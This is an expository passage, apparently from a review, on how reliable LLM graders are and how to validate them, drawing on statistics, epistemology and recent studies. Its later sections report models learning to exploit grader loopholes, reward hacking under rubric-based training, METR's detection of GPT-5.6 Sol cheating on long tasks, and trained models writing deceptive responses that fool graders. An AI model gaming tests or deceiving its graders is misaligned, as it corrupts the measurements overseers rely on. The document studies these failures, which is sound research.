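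*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (ICLR 2025) describes the condition in its abstract as a judge "no more accurate than the evaluated model". This is slightly looser than the theorem, which concerns the accuracy of the grader's *verdicts*. On a question with four options, a grader whose own answer is wrong will still correctly reject a different wrong answer. Its verdicts can therefore be more accurate than its answers, so a grader that knows less than the model may not meet the theorem's condition. The limit doesn't apply when checking is much easier than solving, as with the factors of a large number. A more general version of the result gives a limit of 2/ε for prediction-powered inference when the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, so the limit is four if it makes half as many.

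The experiments used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench. On MMLU, the grader's own answers replaced the answer key, and on MT-Bench, GPT-4's choices replaced those of experts who had compared pairs of replies. The factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Letting the grader express a degree of confidence raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, it then slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5% less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

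These models are old, but the limit also applies to newer graders, because the models under test improve too. Evaluators may do somewhat better by dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each, though Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely gained more than a factor of two over ordinary sampling from the same groups.

### Putting limits on the error rates

The factor-of-two limit exists because the evaluator has to learn the grader's errors for each model from the same few trusted labels. An evaluator who already knew the error rates could do much better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* shows that known rates multiply the value of each trusted label by 1 + r²N/n, where N is the number of outputs with only a verdict and n is the number of trusted labels. This factor is about 3 in the running example, and it keeps growing as the grader judges more outputs.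 But the rates are never known exactly, and rates borrowed from elsewhere can be badly wrong.

The paper, which first appeared in April 2026, proposes a compromise called constrained maximum likelihood estimation. The method treats the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity as three unknowns and finds the values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, it therefore also uses the share of correct outputs in the trusted sample. The sensitivity and specificity must each stay within a 75% credible interval calculated from the trusted sample, and a smaller sample gives wider intervals. The grader in the example rejected 128 of 160 wrong outputs, so its specificity would have to lie between about 76% and 83%.

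These ranges come from the same labels as the rest of the estimate, so they add no outside knowledge. They reduce the estimate's variance by excluding error rates that the labels make unlikely. But a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, and when it does, the estimate is somewhat biased. The paper analyses a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes the error rates at single values. In that case, the variance shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate but the bias from a wrong value remains, so fixing the rates helps most when there are few labels and eventually does harm.

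The measured gains are modest. On one dataset of toxic comments and another of unsafe replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, roughly the gain from 10% more trusted labels. A version that estimates error rates separately for outputs on which the grader is more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%, again with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The proof of the factor-of-two limit doesn't strictly cover the method, because the method accepts some bias, but the results don't suggest that it makes trusted labels unnecessary. The theory also covers only fixed error rates, so only experiments support using ranges based on the data.

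### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

For many tasks nobody has a better method than asking several people, and researchers want to know whether a model could take over from one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

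1. Leave out one annotator and treat the others' labels as the standard.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and the omitted annotator match the others.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. (Ties count towards both.)
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost.
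5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more, so the test is most lenient about replacing the best annotators. For example, the model can still win if it does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items and the expert does at least as well as the model on 85%.

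Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method, but results varied widely within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A researcher who tested only the overall score could miss this difference.

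*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the labels falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). The pass rate rose to 47% when each model used its best of five prompting methods, though trying five methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

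Passing either test is a reason to use the model in place of another annotator, but it is not evidence that the model's labels are true. Calderon and colleagues assume that no true labels are available, and they prove that on tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model under their test reproduces the annotators' majority vote. Suppose three annotators all copy the length of the 1989 Cape Town race from the same mistaken web page. A model that repeats their figure gets the best possible score on that item, while a model that gives the right figure scores worse than all three. Omar and colleagues' test has the same property, because a shared mistake keeps agreement high.

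This hardly matters on questions where the annotators' shared judgement is itself the standard, such as how well a summary reads. On factual questions, Calderon and colleagues go too far in claiming that researchers who apply the test can "confidently rely on" the model's labels. The model can be no worse than the people it replaces and still be wrong often enough to distort a score. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could make a poor model look good by comparing it with careless annotators, and they ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed. Even when researchers apply the test honestly, a pass doesn't provide the model's sensitivity or specificity, so an evaluator can't use it to correct a score.

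### From a corrected average to a single output

Correcting the weaker model's score from 35% to 20% doesn't change any of the grader's individual verdicts. The correction estimates the grader's net error across all the outputs, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. If a grader accepts 50 wrong outputs and rejects 50 correct ones, its average needs no correction, even though 100 of its verdicts are wrong.

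The 54% chance that an accepted output from this model is correct is also an average, and the trusted sample only narrows it to roughly 43% to 66%. Suppose 30 of the 70 accepted outputs in the sample answered easy questions and 28 of those were correct, while the other 40 answered hard questions and only 10 were correct. An accepted answer then has about a 93% chance of being correct if the question is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard, so a user who relied on the overall figure would be badly misled about both.

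An evaluator can estimate the grader's error rate separately for each kind of question, but dividing the sample further leaves fewer trusted labels in each group and makes the estimates less certain. Outputs within a group will still differ in ways that affect whether they are correct, so someone has to check a particular answer to learn whether it is right.

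## Whether graders can be validated without circularity

A trusted sample measures a grader's errors only if the sample's labels are right. If an expert wrote the labels, the evaluator needs a reason to think the expert is reliable on this kind of question. Comparing the expert with a better expert raises the same question about the better one. Eventually the evaluator must either rely on someone nobody has checked or go back to a grader that still needed to be checked.

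### The fuel gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave an example of what goes wrong when someone checks a source against itself. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge was right this time. The next day it reads a quarter, and she reasons in the same way. After ten days she has counted ten successes and no failures, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

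Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. If the needle had been stuck at "full", she would have counted ten successes too.

Validation is circular when an evaluator has a model label outputs and then tests that model as a grader against its own labels. The circularity is harder to notice when a similar model wrote the labels. Suppose the grader and the labeller both mark outputs as right or wrong, and each misjudges 20% of them, including 15% that both misjudge. They agree on 90% of outputs, so the evaluator concludes that the grader is 90% accurate when it is really 80% accurate.

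### What is wrong with the reasoning

Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and inferences are all reliable, so each step she takes seems justified under reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends to any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable.

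The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains the problem with forbidding circular validation. Suppose nobody may rely on a source without first knowing that it is reliable, and nobody can know that it is reliable without first knowing that some of its reports are true. Then nobody can start relying on any source, and a second source doesn't help because the same rule applies to it. Ancient sceptics called this the problem of the criterion, and James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

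Philosophers who reject Roxanne's conclusion disagree about where she went wrong. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that she went wrong at the start, because she had no reason to trust the gauge. She was therefore never justified in believing that the tank was full, or in believing anything she inferred from that. He adds that it is hard to place the mistake any later, because if she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly stay neutral about whether the gauge is right.

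Barnett's diagnosis suits a grader that nobody has tested, but it seems to bring back the regress, since every source would need support before anyone could use it. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum offers a different diagnosis, that Roxanne's procedure could never have counted against the gauge. He calls this a "no-lose investigation", since she can predict before she starts that every reading will count as a success. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man and orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and convincingly if he doesn't. Even if the stories are true, the king learns nothing from them, because he would have heard such stories either way.

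William Alston was more tolerant of circular arguments. He held that people can check whether their senses are reliable only by using them, and that such a check can still justify believing that their senses are reliable if they in fact are. But he admitted that such a check doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust, because a believer in crystal balls could defend them the same way. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, also oppose a blanket ban on such reasoning and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough.

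An evaluator can leave much of this dispute unresolved. Titelbaum's diagnosis is the most useful in practice because it suggests asking, before running any validation study, what result would show that the grader is bad. If no result would, the study is worthless. A test that can fail may still be weak, because a good result is informative only if a bad grader would have been unlikely to get it. The grader in the example could have failed the comparison with the similar model if the two had disagreed often, but the comparison could never have exposed the 15% of outputs on which they made the same mistake.

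Roxanne could get such a result by lowering a dipstick into the tank. As Titelbaum notes, philosophers call this an independent check without explaining what makes it independent. A reasonable answer is that whatever makes the gauge wrong, such as a stuck needle or a bad wire, is unlikely to make the dipstick wrong in the same way. She reads both with her eyes, but that doesn't undermine the check unless she has reason to think her eyes would make a false gauge reading match the dipstick.

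### How thermometers became trustworthy

The scientists who built the first accurate thermometers had no independent way to check them, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A maker would mark the height of the liquid in the tube at the freezing and boiling points of water, then divide the distance into 100 equal parts. The divisions are correct only if the liquid expands evenly between the two points. Checking this requires knowing the temperatures in between, which requires a thermometer.

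When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol read about 44, and one filled with water about 26. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and the mercury thermometer's readings came closest to the calculated values. But the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and nobody could check that without a thermometer.

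In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without assuming that any substance expands evenly with temperature. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, two thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same conditions. He therefore built each type in different ways and compared the readings. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, because the glass also expands, and each kind expands differently. Air thermometers still gave nearly the same readings when he varied the density of the air inside them. Regnault therefore adopted air as his standard, though he did not claim to have shown that it expands evenly.

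A thermometer could fail this test, and mercury thermometers did, so this wasn't bootstrapping. But passing doesn't show that a thermometer is right, since all air thermometers might err by the same amount. They do differ slightly from the absolute scale that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, derived from the theory of heat. Physicists worked out the corrections partly from measurements they had made with ordinary thermometers.

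Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". People begin with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. For temperature, the earliest standard was touch. People accepted the first instruments, which showed that one thing was hotter than another but had no numbered scale, partly because they mostly agreed with touch. Later, people trusted the instruments over touch. Lukewarm water, for example, feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold, while the instrument gives a single reading. People didn't have to prove that touch was reliable before using it, or keep trusting it when it conflicted with something better.

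An evaluator can copy Regnault's tests of thermometers by changing things that shouldn't affect a grader's verdict. For example, the evaluator can show a grader the same two replies in both orders. The grader fails if the order changes which reply it picks. As with thermometers, a pass is stronger evidence when the evaluator has varied more, and rewording the prompt while keeping the same model changes very little. Even graders from different companies share some mistakes, and they would agree on those however the evaluator varied the prompt.

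### When nobody knows the right result

The sociologist Harry Collins was much less optimistic about such tests. In *Changing Order* (1985), he discusses the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built their own detectors and mostly found nothing. To find out whether the waves were there, physicists needed a good detector. But to tell whether a detector was good, they had to check that its results were correct, which required already knowing whether the waves were there. Collins called this problem the "experimenters' regress".

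A known result usually breaks the circle. For example, someone can test a powerful laser by seeing whether it burns through an object. With gravitational waves, nobody knew the right result. Collins argued that the experiments and the rules of scientific method could not settle the question by themselves, and that scientists settled it partly through persuasion and judgements about whom to believe.

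Allan Franklin, a physicist who also writes about the history and philosophy of physics, replied in 1994 that Weber's critics had good evidence. They had fed pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their method of analysis picked out these pulses better than Weber's did. When some of them tried his method on their own data, they still found no waves. Weber also made mistakes. He had reported signals arriving at the same moment at his detector and another laboratory's, but because of a time-zone error he had compared recordings made more than four hours apart.

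Collins had anticipated part of this. A test pulse is a substitute for a gravitational wave, and anyone who relies on it assumes that the two are similar enough. Weber claimed that his method was better suited to the real signals. Franklin accepted that calibration isn't always decisive and relied on the evidence as a whole. He seems to have the stronger argument about Weber, because the time-zone mistake showed that Weber's analysis had found matching signals where there should have been none, which is damaging whatever gravitational waves are like.

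Collins's point about substitutes still applies to AI graders. Evaluators often test a grader on outputs in which they have planted errors, because they then know the right verdict. A grader that catches these errors may miss the ones that models make on their own, and the test can't show how often.

### Whether an error can reach the grader

Even a perfect validation study covers only the grader and the facts as they were at the time. In the August 2026 preprint *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds asks what a system needs to find and repair a *new* error. He argues that a system's words can have meaning and refer to real things even if the system can't find or repair such errors. For example, a laboratory test and a language model might both produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence means the same in both cases, but if the sample had contained 5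 mg, only the laboratory's figure would have changed.

Reynolds applies his five conditions to what he calls an arrangement, which is a model plus any records, instruments, checking programs and human reviewers that can still affect its output. An arrangement can correct a new error only if it meets all five conditions to some degree, along one connected path. The table applies the conditions to a stored reference answer, a grader that searches the web for evidence, and a laboratory test for lead.

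| Condition | Stored reference answer | Grader that searches the web | Laboratory test for lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in the fact reach the arrangement | Not once the answer is stored | Only if a page that the grader finds records them | Yes, through each new sample |
| The arrangement can detect a mismatch | Only if someone rechecks the answer | Yes, if the page conflicts with the output | Yes, if staff also test samples with a known lead content |
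| The check doesn't repeat the original error | Not if the checker uses the author's web page | Not if the page and the output have the same source | Yes, if someone else prepared and measured the known samples |
| The mismatch shows what needs fixing | Sometimes | Often unclear, since either the page or the output may be wrong | Usually, since a wrong reading on a known sample points to the instrument or the procedure |
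| A correction follows in time | Only if the benchmark's owners change the key and rescore the models | Only if the verdict can still change | Yes, if staff recalibrate and withhold doubtful results |

SimpleQA's answer of 105 kilometres for the 1989 Cape Town race meets none of these conditions by itself. Reynolds would count the trainers' original check against web pages as an inherited constraint, but that check can't correct the answer if someone later finds the organisers' survey and it gives a different length.

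A grader that searches the web is better placed because it might find the survey, but it can also fail without anyone noticing. Reynolds lists ordinary causes, such as an out-of-date index, a passage cut off in the middle, or a page that resembles the question in wording but doesn't answer it. And if the search returns the page the benchmark's author used, the grader confirms the reference answer without checking it independently.

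The last condition is easy to forget. In another of Reynolds's examples, a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted, but everyone ignores the alert, so the readings stay wrong. Similarly, a benchmark stays wrong if its owners receive accurate reports of faulty items and never change the answer key.

Meeting the conditions shows that correction is possible, but not that it happens often enough. Reynolds proposes experiments on real systems but reports none. To test whether a checker is independent, he suggests measuring how often it repeats a system's errors and how often it objects when the system is right. This is a sensible measure, but an evaluator needs correct labels to calculate it. The regress therefore remains, although the evaluator now only has to find a limited number of cases in which the truth is easier to establish than usual.

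### A benchmark with revisable labels

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University tried to build a benchmark whose labels can be corrected in this way. The benchmark is meant to test programs that check the claims in "deep research" reports, which are long reviews that AI systems write from many sources. The team asked doctoral students who had published in the relevant fields to label claims from reports on their own specialities.

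The researchers mixed in 143 claims whose status they already knew, without telling the students which ones they were. They had made 120 of these by putting an error into a real sentence, for example by removing a qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources clearly supported. The students labelled 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, so the students must have accepted many of the altered sentences.

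Huang and colleagues then introduced a procedure called audit-then-score:

1. A fact-checking program, the challenger, labels the same claims.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this with the case for the current label, and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The program is scored against the revised labels.

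The students acted as auditors in three rounds, with a better challenger each time, and their accuracy on the known claims rose to 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a plain-language account of the work, attributes the gain to the change of role, arguing that comparing two cases is easier than starting from scratch. That is plausible, but the students also saw the same claims up to four times, and no group rechecked the claims without a challenger. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of auditing from the benefit of more time.

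A breakdown of one round, evidently the first, is better evidence that the students were not just deferring to the program. Among the known claims, the program was right about 40 that the students had got wrong, and they corrected 32 of these. It was wrong about 23 that they had got right, and they switched to the wrong answer on only 4. The students' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, which was higher than the program's 72.7%.

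The program was also wrong on the other 16 mistaken labels, and the students corrected none of them. The procedure sends the auditor only cases where the label and the challenger disagree, so mistakes they share normally don't get audited.

This has an odd effect on scores. Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 claims as supported or unsupported, and 100 of the labels are wrong. A challenger misjudges 150 of the claims, so its true accuracy is 85%. On 60 of those 150, it makes the same mistake as the label and so raises no dispute. It disputes 130 labels, of which 90 are correct and 40 are wrong. The table assumes that the auditor accepts all 40 correct challenges.

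| | Wrong labels | Challenger's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 100 | 87% |
| Auditor rejects every mistaken challenge | 60 | 91% |
| Auditor accepts a third of the mistaken challenges | 90 | 94% |
| Auditor accepts half of the mistaken challenges | 105 | 95.5% |

Labels improve as long as the auditor accepts more correct challenges than mistaken ones. Huang and colleagues' students easily met that condition on the known claims. But even a perfect auditor moves the challenger's score further from its true accuracy, because the challenger agrees with every wrong label that remains. A rival that gets those 60 mislabeled claims right loses marks on them.

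Huang and colleagues used their own program, DeepFact-Eval, as the challenger in the second and third rounds, then scored it on the labels it had helped revise. With GPT-4.1 as its underlying model, it reached 83.4%, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. Most of the rivals were never used to challenge labels, so DeepFact-Eval's true lead may be smaller than 14 points. It is probably still the best of these programs, because none of the others beat it on the known claims, whose answers were fixed in advance.

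The known claims also provide little evidence of how accurate the released labels are. Of the known claims, 84% contained errors, but only 27% of the benchmark's other claims and the unaltered known ones combined were labelled unsupported. Auditors who simply became more suspicious would improve on the known claims and might do worse on the rest. Collins's worry about test pulses applies here too.

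Auditing only disagreements can inflate a program's measured accuracy on someone else's benchmark too. DeepFact-Eval matched 159 of 188 labels (84.6%) on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Huang and colleagues reviewed the 29 disagreements and raised the estimate to 94.7%. They counted the program as right in 12 cases because the dataset's evidence didn't support its label, although poor evidence for a label doesn't make the opposite label true. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17 cases and sided with the program on 4 of those 10, which the researchers scaled up to 7 of 17. They didn't review the 159 agreements, so the estimate could only go up.

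A better audit would include claims that nobody disputes and hide the existing labels. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes such an audit. Two people judged 300 claims against the available evidence without seeing the automatic checkers' labels. On the claims where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from VeriScore, one of the checkers, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels.

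Huang and colleagues recognize that repeated updates may fit the labels to the habits of the challenger and the auditors. They plan to have AI agents do most future audits and to bring experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the labels. Agents built on the same model as the challenger are likely to accept some of its mistakes, so the expert review is important. It will catch mistakes shared by the label and the challenger only if the experts also examine a random selection of undisputed claims and judge them before reading anyone else's argument.

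## How selection and training change a grader's error rate

Even accurately measured error rates can mislead an evaluator if someone then uses the grader to choose outputs. The measured rates hold for ordinary outputs, but outputs kept because the grader accepted them contain a disproportionate share of its mistakes. A model trained on the grader's verdicts can also learn to produce more outputs that the grader misjudges.

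### Sixteen answers to one question

Developers often have a model write several answers to a question and use one that the grader accepts. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, all wrong, and the grader has a specificity of 0.80, meaning it rejects 80% of wrong answers. If its errors are independent across the answers, it rejects all 16 with probability 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. Otherwise it accepts at least one, and the user gets a wrong answer that the grader approved. The chance of this is 20% with a single wrong answer and about 97% with 16, even though the grader's specificity on each answer is the same.

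The 97% figure falls if the grader's errors aren't independent. If the model writes the same wrong answer 16 times and the grader treats every copy alike, the chance of a wrong acceptance stays at 20%. With four different wrong answers, each written four times, the chance is 59%. Some questions may also be harder to grade than others. If the grader accepts 40% of wrong answers to half of the questions and none to the other half, its average specificity is still 0.80, but it accepts at least one of 16 wrong answers on only about 50% of questions.

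In Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a formula gives the result for a single question when the system picks at random among the accepted answers:

chance of submitting a correct answer = (share of accepted answers that are correct) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

Here s is the probability that the grader accepts any one answer, and n is the number of answers. Generating more answers moves the second factor closer to 1 but doesn't change the first, so the product can't exceed the first factor, which is zero for a question the model never solves.

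The damage therefore depends on how a model's failures are spread. The table is for the weaker model from the earlier example, which is right 20% of the time, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.80 and independent errors.

| | Questions with an accepted answer | Submitted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question, either pattern of failures | 35% | 54% |
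| 16 answers, model has a 20% chance on every question | 99.9% | 54% |
| 16 answers, model always solves a fifth of the questions and never the rest | 98% | 20% |

A trusted sample of single answers would give the same results for both patterns. But in the last row, an accepted answer is hardly more likely to be correct than an ungraded one.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found an effect of this kind in mathematics. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker had accepted one and rejected another. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. The problems that needed more attempts were also harder, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole rise. Some of the wrong solutions also seem to have reached the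 right answer by bad reasoning. Two grader models put the 49% figure at only 24% and 13%, so rechecking the accepted solutions with them would have missed many of the wrong ones. Rechecking with another grader often fails in this way. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight grader models.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that a grader's acceptance of wrong answers limits the accuracy of resampling, however much computing power a developer uses. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

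### Picking the answer with the highest score

A developer can use a grader's scores to choose among several answers to the same question by taking the one with the highest score. The grader then has to rank those answers correctly, which the usual validation study doesn't test. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but picking the response it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one.

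Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got poor responses from every model, and GPT-5's scores and the reference scores both tended to be low on those prompts. That agreement doesn't help in choosing among four responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied.

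GPT-5 did much better when it compared two responses directly. On 7,000 pairs, its choices achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the responses separately. Those pairs included 500 easy ones in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. The advantage was less consistent when GPT-5 chose among four responses. Some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference scores.

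Overall results can hide other kinds of weakness. In a follow-up test by Usami and colleagues, a grader met both of their overall standards on 485 items. But with the prompt that required a material advantage, it chose the answer labelled better on only 58 of the 154 items about following precise instructions, counting ties as misses. A developer who used it to select responses to such instructions would gain much less than the overall result suggests.

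### Training on the grader's verdicts

Selecting among a model's outputs doesn't change the model, so a wrong answer that the grader would accept can get through only if the model happens to write it. Training on the grader's verdicts makes the model write such answers more often. Suppose a grader accepts one kind of wrong answer and rejects all others. If that kind makes up 20% of the model's wrong answers, the grader's specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects) is 0.80. If training raises the 20% to 70%, specificity falls to 0.30, even though the grader would still give the same verdict on any particular answer.

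In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that a grader's error rate only partly predicts which of its flaws a model will learn to exploit. They trained a small model against seven graders and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that graders sometimes accept. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model wrote it before training by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where any kind took hold, the kind with the highest product did so first. The kind that the grader accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

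A grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would learn to exploit it. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate of two related graders in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three. It never exploited either on easy problems. The training method compares answers to the same question. On a hard question, a worthless answer may be the only one the grader accepts, so training reinforces it strongly.

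The researchers first had to teach the model to write these worthless answers, because it almost never wrote them on its own. Their results therefore show which flaw a model finds first, but not how often models find one in practice. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that, without such preparation, a model learned to exploit its grader even though the grader had reference answers, which caused the training run to collapse.

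### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this problem. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, and the paper calls its scores the ground truth. The researchers had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of responses and used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by picking the highest-scored of n responses or by reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write responses that score well.

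As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- picking the best response: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For the best of n responses, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 10 for 60,000. The researchers chose the first formula from results with up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores.

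Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose proxy score is 2 points above average will then have a gold score about 1 point above average, because half of the excess is noise. Stronger selection would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score, but would never lower it. The fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that becomes more common among responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

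Later studies have extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits training methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and worked out how the amount of data affects the possible gain. That gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once data is the limit, further optimisation risks doing harm, and adding data increases the gain very slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

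Recent grader models show the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading its responses against lists of criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold grader on separate test questions. Claude's score for the model's test responses peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If Claude were merely a stricter grader, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they wouldn't have fallen while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

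The size of the problem depends heavily on the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three leading models check the criteria that the training grader credited a model with newly satisfying. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The better grader gave less wrong credit but did not eliminate it.

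### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

A capable model can also get a high score by exploiting the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. It isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses a forbidden strategy, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

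| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these results robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first result would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the last equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

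The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 30 hours. It cheats on four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below, at or above 30 hours, depending on the rule. If the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks in the set, the horizon has to be extrapolated.

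The rules also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but it may understate what the model could do, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model satisfies the scoring program. Leaving out the cheating attempts would be reasonable if they resembled the others, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. All three results depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule.

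METR concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on other evidence that included the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Checking a grader after optimisation

One way to address these problems is to evaluate the trained model with a grader that wasn't used in training. In the studies by Yang and Mahmoud and their colleagues, separate graders revealed failures that the training scores had hidden. But a model can also learn to produce outputs that other graders wrongly score highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao's design with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold grader. Models trained against graders that didn't reason before answering showed the familiar decline in gold scores.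 Models trained against graders that did reason earned very high gold scores by writing deceptive responses.

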